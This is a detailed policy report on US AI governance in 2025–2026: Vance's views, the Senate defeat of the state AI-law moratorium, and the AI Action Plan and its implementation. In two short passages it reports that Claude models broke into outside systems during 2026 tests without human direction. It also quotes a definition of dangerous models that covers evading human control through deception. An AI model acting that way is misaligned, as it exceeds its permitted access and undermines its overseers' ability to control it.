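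Safety researchers had expected some change of priorities in Paris, but they had also expected governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley. The first RUSI article describes them as wondering where to go next. The second describes the side events, where researchers presented a year's progress on managing AI risks, as somewhat reassuring. In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote about the more surprising parts of the speech. He added that some of its main themes, including the warnings about overregulation and the emphasis on American leadership, were roughly what people had expected.

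The summits continued, but safety was no longer their theme. The Paris declaration named several forthcoming meetings, in Kigali and elsewhere, none with "safety" in its title. India hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in the same week as Vance's speech, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025.

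### Vance's background and what he has said since

Vance came to politics from venture capital. He worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, and later co-founded his own firm, Narya Capital, with money from investors including Thiel and Andreessen. Thiel then spent heavily to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Given these ties, it is unsurprising that Vance's suspicion of safety rules resembles Andreessen's, but he has never been a reliable ally of big technology companies. GZERO Media noted his praise for Lina Khan, who supported AI regulation and brought antitrust cases against several of these companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden.

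His later remarks are more uneasy about AI than the Paris speech. In May 2026 he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". That September, according to *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026), he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, referring to a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. He also thought it "kind of satanic" to ask AI for marriage advice. This is discomfort with how people treat the technology rather than fear that it will escape control.

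In mid-September the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for caution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Vance responded with the suspicion he had voiced in Paris. He found it "a little bit weird" that frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on new rules that would address the risks and keep America ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

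Within days he added a second complaint, which the Times of Oman summed up in the headline *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). The complaint is a fair challenge to the companies' sincerity, but it is an odd way to dismiss their warnings, since anyone who tells companies not to build a "Frankenstein" accepts that they might build something dangerous.

At the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance addressed existential risk from AI directly. He said many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. "That's just not gonna happen," he said, as quoted in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*. This goes beyond his Paris speech because he is now judging how likely the disaster is. The article doesn't explain why he is so certain.

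In the same remarks, he called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models and said the best protection was good cyber defence. He was describing hackers using AI as a tool, but Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that year without a hacker directing them. Vance wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and to add regulation only if those failed. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm, which should encourage ordinary care. It offers much less protection against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue or causes more damage than any company could pay for.

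In October Vance compared the alarm over AI, and attempts to regulate it, with the official response to Covid-19, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Covid killed millions of people, so the comparison doesn't imply that AI is harmless. Many critics of the pandemic measures accepted that Covid was deadly but still thought the measures did too much harm. Vance had made a similar argument about AI safety in Paris.

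Vance's position has changed most on jobs. In Paris he said that industry leaders who worried about workers were missing the point. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his ideas would become policy, and quoted a Stanford expert who was not surprised that the administration had no plan for AI's effects on the workforce. On 1 December, at Samford University in Alabama, Vance warned that AI could produce extreme inequality and turn Americans into "wage slaves", according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026). He also returned to political bias in AI models, which he called a threat to free speech, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*.

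## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May to July 2025

Three months after Vance warned in Paris against overregulating AI, Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to stop every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill containing many of Trump's tax and spending priorities. The bill passed the House by one vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium several times to comply with Senate rules and try to win over doubters in his own party. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

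### Who wanted the moratorium

In May 2024, a year before the House bill, Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold back state AI regulation. In May 2025, Sam Altman told Cruz at a Senate hearing that he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with fifty different sets of rules. Altman wanted one light set of federal rules rather than no rules at all. House Republicans produced their moratorium text within days of the hearing.

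The moratorium became the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Sacks and Kratsios backed it from the White House. Andreessen Horowitz, which had argued for some time that complicated rules hurt start-ups more than established companies, also supported it. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee collected endorsements from other industries in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The National Association of Manufacturers wanted to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork of AI regulations", and the National Retail Federation endorsed a temporary halt to enforcement.

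Anthropic was the exception among the leading developers. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-changing technology. He wanted Congress to make developers publish how they test their models for dangers and respond to the results.

### The clause in the House bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft of 11 May (2025) gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace its old computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

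The last of these terms covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. That included much more than chatbots, such as credit scores and the formulas insurers use to set premiums.

Before the full House voted, Republicans narrowed the clause to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The interstate commerce limit made little difference, because few AI products stay within one state. Under the exemption, states could still have prosecuted crimes involving AI, but could not have fined companies for breaking civil rules written for AI.

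The House-passed text of *HR 1* contains the other exceptions. States could keep laws that mainly served to clear obstacles to AI or speed up permits, as well as requirements in general laws that treated AI the same as other systems that do a similar job. They could also charge reasonable fees.

But the drafters joined these exceptions with the word "and". Taken literally, this meant a state law without a criminal penalty had to meet all of them, so it had to promote AI as well as treat it fairly. Ordinary consumer protection laws don't promote AI, so a state would have needed to persuade a judge either that Congress had meant "or" or that its law did not regulate AI.

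The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Trump called the whole package "arguably the most significant piece of Legislation" in American history, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, cast a decisive vote for the bill and later admitted that she had not known the AI clause was there.

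### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

Republicans held fifty-three Senate seats, seven short of the sixty votes that most bills need. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass with a simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes provisions that are not really about the budget from such bills. Any senator can object to a provision, and the presiding officer then decides the objection on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the Senate's rules.

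Sixty senators can vote to waive the rule. The Vice President can also reject the parliamentarian's advice when presiding, but that had not happened for fifty years, according to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned against the moratorium.

The House clause was easy to challenge because stopping a state from enforcing its own law neither spends nor raises federal money, and the moratorium had nothing to do with the Commerce Department's computers. On 3 June, the Democratic sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill against biased algorithms, promised to object if the clause stayed in. The speech is printed in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025).

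Cruz published his answer two days later. States that wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress had created in 2021 to extend fast internet access, would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The programme already had $42.45 billion, and his text added $500 million that states could also spend on AI infrastructure. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces his text in full. Inside Global Tech (2025) explains that Cruz had a much better chance of persuading the parliamentarian because the moratorium now affected who could receive federal money.

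The dispute then moved to how much money a state would risk. Cruz said that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. A committee aide had told reporters that it would also cover any BEAD money not yet committed to states, but the Commerce Department had said in December 2024 that none was left, according to ArcaMax. If so, the condition did not put any of the earlier BEAD money at risk.

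But the text let the department take back BEAD grants from any state that broke the moratorium, and it did not limit that power to new grants. LawAI, a legal research institute, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, both concluded that the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. States had not yet committed any of the money to internet providers, so Cantwell warned that the condition could freeze broadband construction across the country.

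Reason (2025) reported that the parliamentarian cleared the provision on 21 June. By then, according to Axios (2025), Cruz had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". Within days he changed the text again, apparently because the parliamentarian had asked him to. *The AI moratorium*, a commentary for LawAI (Bullock, 2025), explains that a state could now refuse its share of the $500 million and keep both its AI laws and its old grant. But if it accepted any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, the department could still take back everything.

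Cruz's office called this a voluntary programme, which was true for a state that declined the money. A state that accepted would have taken a greater risk, because its legislature would have had to guess in 2025 that it would not need to regulate AI before 2035.

### The deal with Marsha Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was Cruz's most important opponent. On 18 June she joined Cantwell and their states' attorneys general in denouncing the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported. At the end of the month, Cruz offered her a compromise that shortened the pause to five years and replaced the troublesome "and" with wording that let a state law qualify under either main exception.

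The compromise also let states keep some kinds of general law. The list in the Congressional Record includes laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last item mattered in Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

Each of these laws still had to regulate AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The compromise did not define "undue", so a company accused of harming children could have argued in court that the state's child safety law was too burdensome to enforce against its AI. According to IAPP, Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Her comparison was exaggerated, since the pause would have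 applied only in states that took the money, but it would have given companies in those states a new defence.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June, hours before the vote. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before and that it "would have passed easily". He blamed outside interests, including the Chinese government, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader, transgender groups and left-wing groups that wanted states to "mandate woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors who had also opposed the moratorium.

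Cruz ended his speech by withdrawing the compromise. He said many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the subject, and suggested a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment, which struck the whole section. Blackburn replied that there had been "problems with the language" of the deal, and thanked him for his efforts. The Senate held a recorded vote anyway, in the early hours of 1 July. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

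The tally of 99 to 1 therefore overstates the opposition. Once Cruz had given up, his supporters had nothing to gain from voting for an unpopular measure. The contest had been much closer before then. If all forty-seven senators on the Democratic side voted to strike the section, they needed only four Republicans to join them. Blackburn was one, and Axios (2025) reported that Josh Hawley of Missouri had planned since early June to force a vote with Democratic help. Cruz might have won with Blackburn's support.

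The amendment removed both the $500 million and the conditions on it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy. Trump and his allies in Congress took up preemption again within months.

### What Utah would have lost

Utah requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Cantwell used this law as her example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo she wrote before Cruz's last changes. It was a shrewd choice for an argument with Republicans, who run Utah's government. The state's BEAD allocation was $317 million.

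| Version | Could Utah have enforced its disclosure rule? | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | No, for ten years | Utah could not have paid to keep the rule |
| House, 22 May | No, for ten years | The same |
| Senate, 5 June | Yes, by giving up BEAD money | Its share of the new $500 million and, if LawAI and Cantwell were right, the $317 million too |
| Senate, late June | Yes, by refusing the new money | Its share of the new $500 million |
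| Blackburn–Cruz deal, 30 June | Yes, by refusing the new money | The same, but the pause would have lasted five years |
| Final act, 4 July | Yes | Nothing, although no state received the $500 million |

The exceptions in the House bill would not have covered Utah's rule, because it places a requirement on AI that other software doesn't face and Utah enforces it with civil fines. Under the Blackburn–Cruz deal, Utah's lawyers could have argued that the rule was a consumer protection law against deceptive practices. They would probably have lost, because the deal protected only laws of general application and this one is about AI.

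If the Commerce Department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the original BEAD money, Utah would have received about $3.7 million. Accepting it would have put $317 million of the state's original funding at risk, about 85 times as much.

A state might have been able to challenge that threat in court. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to withdraw states' existing Medicaid funding to make them expand the programme. But a state that had freely accepted the new money would have had a weaker case than the states that won in 2012.

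### The patchwork argument and its evidence

Supporters mainly argued that AI companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told reporters in May. He said the Constitution put the federal government in charge of interstate commerce (Fortune, 2025), but he doubted that the House clause would survive the Senate's procedures.

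Moreno had a point. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a strict rule in California can change the product sold in Ohio, where nobody voted for the rule. Different reporting forms and deadlines also cost money without making anyone safer. Meta can hire lawyers to deal with them, but a start-up with ten employees may have to avoid some states.

Thirty-eight states adopted around a hundred AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. That count is a poor measure of the burden on any one company, because many of the measures dealt with unrelated subjects, such as fake videos of election candidates or state agencies' use of AI. A business has a patchwork problem only when several states regulate the same conduct differently.

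Colorado was the best example in June 2025, because no other state had enacted a copy of its 2024 act. But the state had not yet enforced the act's main duties, and it later dropped them without any order from Congress.

When the Senate voted, the burden of state laws on frontier models was still only predicted. California had not yet passed SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act was not yet law. New York later rewrote its act to follow California's closely, which suggests that states can avoid some conflicts by copying one another. Both laws also spare most start-ups, because they cover only the largest models. None of this was certain at the time of the vote, and a company planning for the next five years could reasonably have expected a heavier burden.

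The patchwork argument supports a national standard, but the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. Republicans could not easily have added a federal safety standard to the same bill, because the Byrd rule would probably have excluded it. They could say that a pause would give Congress time to write one, but the companies had been asking for a national standard partly to escape state laws, and a long pause would have given them that relief without one. Ten years is also a very long time in AI, since OpenAI did not exist ten years before the vote.

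Cruz's last versions fit the argument even less well. Bullock pointed out that wealthy states that wanted to regulate AI, such as California and New York, could turn down the money and keep regulating, while poorer and more rural states might take it and stop. Developers would then have faced much the same rules as before in the two states that worried them most, and states would have been newly divided by whether they had accepted money to give up their right to regulate AI.

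### Why Republicans split

Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators objected because they thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some because they did not want to endanger popular broadband grants. Cruz's solution to the Byrd rule had created the second objection. The original ban threatened only state laws, but his version also appeared to threaten rural internet projects, which many Republican voters were waiting for.

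State politicians made the same case from outside Washington. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general sent another letter, and 260 state legislators from all fifty states, about half of them Republicans, sent a third. Conservatives usually like preemption when it removes rules written by Democrats, but this moratorium would also have removed rules that these Republicans had written and signed.

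Many Republicans also distrusted the companies. "This is how you take on big tech!" Sanders wrote after the vote (quoted in The Markup, 2025). Blackburn warned that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Her mention of conservatives refers to the old complaint that social media companies suppressed their opinions.

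Sacks shares that complaint but blames governments more than companies, so he wants fewer rules, whereas Blackburn worried about what companies would do without them. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, agreed with her and wanted states to be able to restrain companies he thought might be "the most powerful corporations in human history".

Blackburn also had local reasons to resist. Musicians and record companies are important in Tennessee, and she announced a campaign for governor in August. As governor, she would have been bound by any limits on the state's powers.

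Her argument on the Senate floor was stronger than any of these motives. She said the Senate had proved it "cannot legislate on emerging technology", and named the bills on online privacy and AI imitations that it had failed to pass. She overstated this a little, because Congress had just passed a law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. But she was right that most state AI laws had no federal equivalent. She was also willing to let federal protections for children and privacy override state law once Congress had passed them.

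Democrats and consumer groups focused on people already harmed by AI or online services. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, was one of several parents who lobbied the Senate after their children died as a result of online harms. She said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", PBS reported. Cantwell warned that the definition of automated decision systems could stop states from supervising self-driving vehicles, insurance algorithms and the models used to set utility prices.

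These complaints were easy for voters to understand, and the moratorium has remained awkward for the Republicans who supported it. Center for American Progress Action, a left-wing campaign group, says many members of Congress who voted for the House version later campaigned for local control over AI data centres. It says the moratorium would have severely restricted that control. This is plausible because the House bill counted hardware as part of an AI system, but no court had to decide the question.

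### How much existential risk figured in the debate

The main Senate speeches contained little about catastrophic risk. Neither Cruz nor Blackburn mentioned extinction, loss of control or biological weapons before the vote. The Democratic speech of 3 June was about weight-loss advertisements aimed at teenage girls, algorithms that deny medical care to old people, and biased hiring software. Greene came closer than any of them to raising catastrophic risk when she said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying the states' hands could be dangerous.

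The opponents had good reason to leave out extinction, since they needed Republican votes and were more likely to win them by talking about children's safety and country musicians' livelihoods. Supporters had no reason to raise a danger they would then have had to dismiss.

The moratorium could have done the most damage to the laws meant to prevent catastrophes. No version exempted rules for frontier models, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require documentation of a kind the moratorium expressly covered. If the House version had become law, California and New York could not have enforced either act until mid-2035. The late June version would have let the states enforce them if they refused the new broadband money.

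A ten-year moratorium is easier to accept for people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero, a decade without state safety laws adds very little risk. Sacks may well have seen the moratorium this way, since he published his post against "Doomer narratives" less than six weeks after the vote.

Most of the moratorium's other supporters didn't need that belief to back it. Retailers and manufacturers could dislike fifty sets of rules without having any opinion about superintelligence. Altman wanted Congress to replace the state laws with a single standard, even though he had signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

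## The AI Action Plan and the end of Biden's AI order

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI, ending the main federal safety requirements for AI developers. Three days later he told his advisers to write a new strategy, which they published as America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, three weeks after the Senate defeated a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

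### What Biden's order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable models report to it regularly. Developers had to describe the training they were doing or planning, who held each model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and how those weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government published its own testing guidance, the reports had to cover any tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence events, or copy itself.

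These duties applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure New York later used in the RAISE Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second for training. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so reporting it could warn officials early about the models someone might train on it.

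The order's definition of a dangerous model included loss of control. It covered models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or allow the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards to stop people using those abilities.

The reporting rules did not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. But the order covered much more than catastrophic risk. Its long passages on racial equity, workers' rights and privacy gave conservatives reasons to dislike it that were unrelated to frontier models.

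### Revocation, and the goal of dominance

Trump revoked seventy-eight of Biden's orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the AI order fifty-ninth, between an order on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons were about diversity programmes, immigration and "climate extremism". He gave none specific to AI, so the revocation is weak evidence of what he thought about catastrophic risk.

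Trump's order of 23 January made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). He told his science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

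Under that test, officials had to ask whether a measure got in the way of dominance, but not whether it reduced a danger. The word "safe" appears in the order only in the title of the order it replaced. Officials could still argue that a safety measure served national security, and some of Biden's measures survived, including rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed.

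### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute was a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers and had no power to regulate them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

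Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains no example of the institute censoring or restricting anyone. Sacks and Andreessen had expressed a similar fear, that officials would use safety as an excuse to control information.

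CAISI would continue much of the AI Safety Institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for abilities that threaten national security. It would also assess foreign models, help write voluntary standards and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI alongside continued safety testing.

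Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion article posted by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risks towards speed and global competition.

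The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on weapons and hacking, and Carvao on loss of control. The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Staff would also look for "covert, malicious behavior", but the department mentioned this only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. An American model can also behave in ways its developer did not intend, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into outside systems in 2026. The words "such as" left CAISI free to test for this, but the list did not require it to.

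### Who wrote the Action Plan, and what companies wanted

Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They called Biden's actions on AI "dangerous", compared AI with the space race and quoted Vance's warning in Paris that heavy regulation could paralyse the technology.

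Dean Ball was the plan's "primary staff drafter", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography, *Dean Woodley Ball*. He came from think tanks rather than venture capital. He joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, thanking both Kratsios and Sacks, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He later announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to help its leaders "shape frontier AI policy", according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*. The start date was almost a year after he left government, so the move is weak evidence that he wrote the plan with OpenAI's interests in mind.

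The public submitted more than 10,000 comments while the administration prepared the plan, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*. OpenAI wanted a secure legal right to train models on copyrighted material, and relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to protect open-source AI, and wanted federal law to override state rules on how companies build models while leaving states to punish harmful uses. Anthropic asked for national security testing of American and foreign models, tighter controls on chip exports, help in protecting models from theft, and better data on AI's effects on the economy.

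The AI Action Plan includes neither preemption of state AI laws, which the President could not have imposed without Congress, nor a right to train on copyrighted work. Andreessen Horowitz got more of what it wanted on open models, which have their own section. The plan states that the decision to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a supportive environment for such releases.

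The plan also includes several of Anthropic's requests. CAISI would test frontier models, security agencies would help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees, and the Census Bureau would help study AI's effects on jobs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had argued that valid and reliable AI systems would earn more trust and so spread faster (CDT (2025)). The plan likewise lists distrust and the lack of clear "risk mitigation standards" among the reasons hospitals and other large organisations have been slow to adopt AI.

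None of this proves that a particular comment changed the plan. National security officials had their own reasons to want model testing, and Sacks had himself praised open-source models.

### The three pillars

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) entry in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan's three main parts, called pillars.

The plan's first pillar is about innovation. Agencies would find and repeal federal rules that held back AI, and use more AI themselves. The government would buy language models only from developers who kept them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risks. The second pillar is about infrastructure, mainly quicker permits for data centres and chip factories, a stronger electricity grid and more electricians. The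 third covers diplomacy and security, including exports of American AI, controls on advanced chips, and the testing of frontier models.

Trump launched the plan on 23 July at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". The Hill and Valley Forum and Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, hosted the event, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Trump also signed three executive orders to accompany the plan, on AI exports, data centre permits and what he called "woke AI" in the federal government. In the White House (2025) press release, Sacks promised to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". Two weeks later, in a post against "Doomer narratives", he called such uses the most likely danger.

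### Federal money for states with AI laws

The AI Action Plan returned to the idea of using federal money against state AI laws. It said that AI-related funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that states should stay free to pass "prudent laws" that did not hold back innovation too much. It did not define "burdensome" or "prudent".

The instructions to agencies are narrower. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal spending, would work with agencies that have discretion over AI-related grants so that they consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its duties.

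If an agency offered grants to help hospitals use AI to read X-rays, a state law banning such tools would clearly hinder the grant. A law like the one California passed two months later, which makes frontier developers publish safety plans, would not change what a hospital could do with the money. On this reading, the provision poses little threat to laws meant to prevent catastrophes. But "may hinder" is vague, and a hostile official could argue that any burden on a developer makes its products more expensive or slower to arrive.

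Unlike Cruz's broadband condition, the provision had no time limit and did not need a vote in Congress. It was also weaker, because agencies could use only the discretion that existing law gave them. Trump went further in his December 2025 order.

### The safety work in the plan

Parts of the AI Action Plan appear to treat some dangers from AI as serious. "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," the plan states, adding that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Andreessen had offered the opposite assurance, that AI is code that people build and control.

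The AI Action Plan proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would cover interpretability (working out from a model's internal workings why it behaves as it does), methods of keeping AI systems under control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make them fail. Safety researchers who worry about existential risk work on the same problems, but the plan gave a different reason for solving them: the armed forces can't make full use of a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

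The AI Action Plan addressed misuse more directly, warning that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It argued that dangers found in American models would preview what adversaries would soon have. It therefore called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models with their developers, and for agencies to prepare to respond when AI systems failed.

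The Action Plan's biosecurity proposals were stricter than Biden's policy. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening an order means checking whether the sequence is dangerous and who the customer is. Biden had ordered a framework to encourage screening. The Action Plan would require every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers that screen properly, and would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

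| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Developers had to report them | No duty to report |
| Safety tests | Developers had to hand over results | CAISI would test models in partnership with developers |
| Loss of control | Part of the definition of a dangerous model | Research on interpretability and control, mainly to make AI dependable in defence |
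| Screening of DNA orders | A framework to encourage it | Compulsory for institutions with federal research money |

The requirements on developers ended, while the government took on more research and testing of its own. That testing depends on companies' cooperation, because nothing in the plan requires a developer to let CAISI test a model. Under Biden's order, a developer that refused would still have had to report its own test results.

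The AI Action Plan mentions neither human extinction nor a permanent loss of human control. Its safety sections cover dangers that are serious even without a risk of extinction, such as terrorists with biological weapons and unreliable military software, so someone who put that risk at zero could have supported everything in them. The plan does promise in its introduction to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which is more open-minded than calling such fears science fiction, as Sacks did that December.

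Business leaders praised the plan in comments collected by the White House and archived by the American Presidency Project. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, liked its focus on "the positive benefits of AI". Because the White House chose the comments, they are weak evidence of general opinion. Anthropic's response is better evidence, because the company had opposed the moratorium. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure, safety research and testing, but still wanted tighter chip controls and a national rule requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who considers AI an existential threat, titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good".

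### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The most thorough check, made after thirteen months, was the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The Washington think tank counted 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence of each as of 27 August 2026.

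| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly carried out | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| No public way to verify | 33 |

"Completed" here means that an agency had produced the public document or programme the plan called for, whether or not it had achieved anything. The last group may include secret work, which is likely because the plan gives so many tasks to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

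Federal agencies adopted AI quickly. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* lists a platform on which civilian agencies can try AI models and a military one that the Pentagon said had passed 1.5 million users. Work on infrastructure was slower. The government had chosen sites for data centres and admitted some projects to a programme meant to speed up federal permits, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centre, new power supply or measurable cut in permitting times that it could credit to the plan.

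The record on safety was mixed. CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it had also published a preliminary study of the hacking abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center considered this a working evaluation service, though it could not tell whether agencies used the findings when they bought AI or protected infrastructure. Because the publications covered only Chinese models, Americans could learn little from them about the dangers of the models that American companies were building.

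The Wilson Center found no sign that the plan's strictest safety proposal, on biosecurity, had produced either the new enforcement mechanisms or the promised system for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Federal research money still came with the 2024 screening rules that grew out of Biden's order, under which suppliers attest that they are following the rules.

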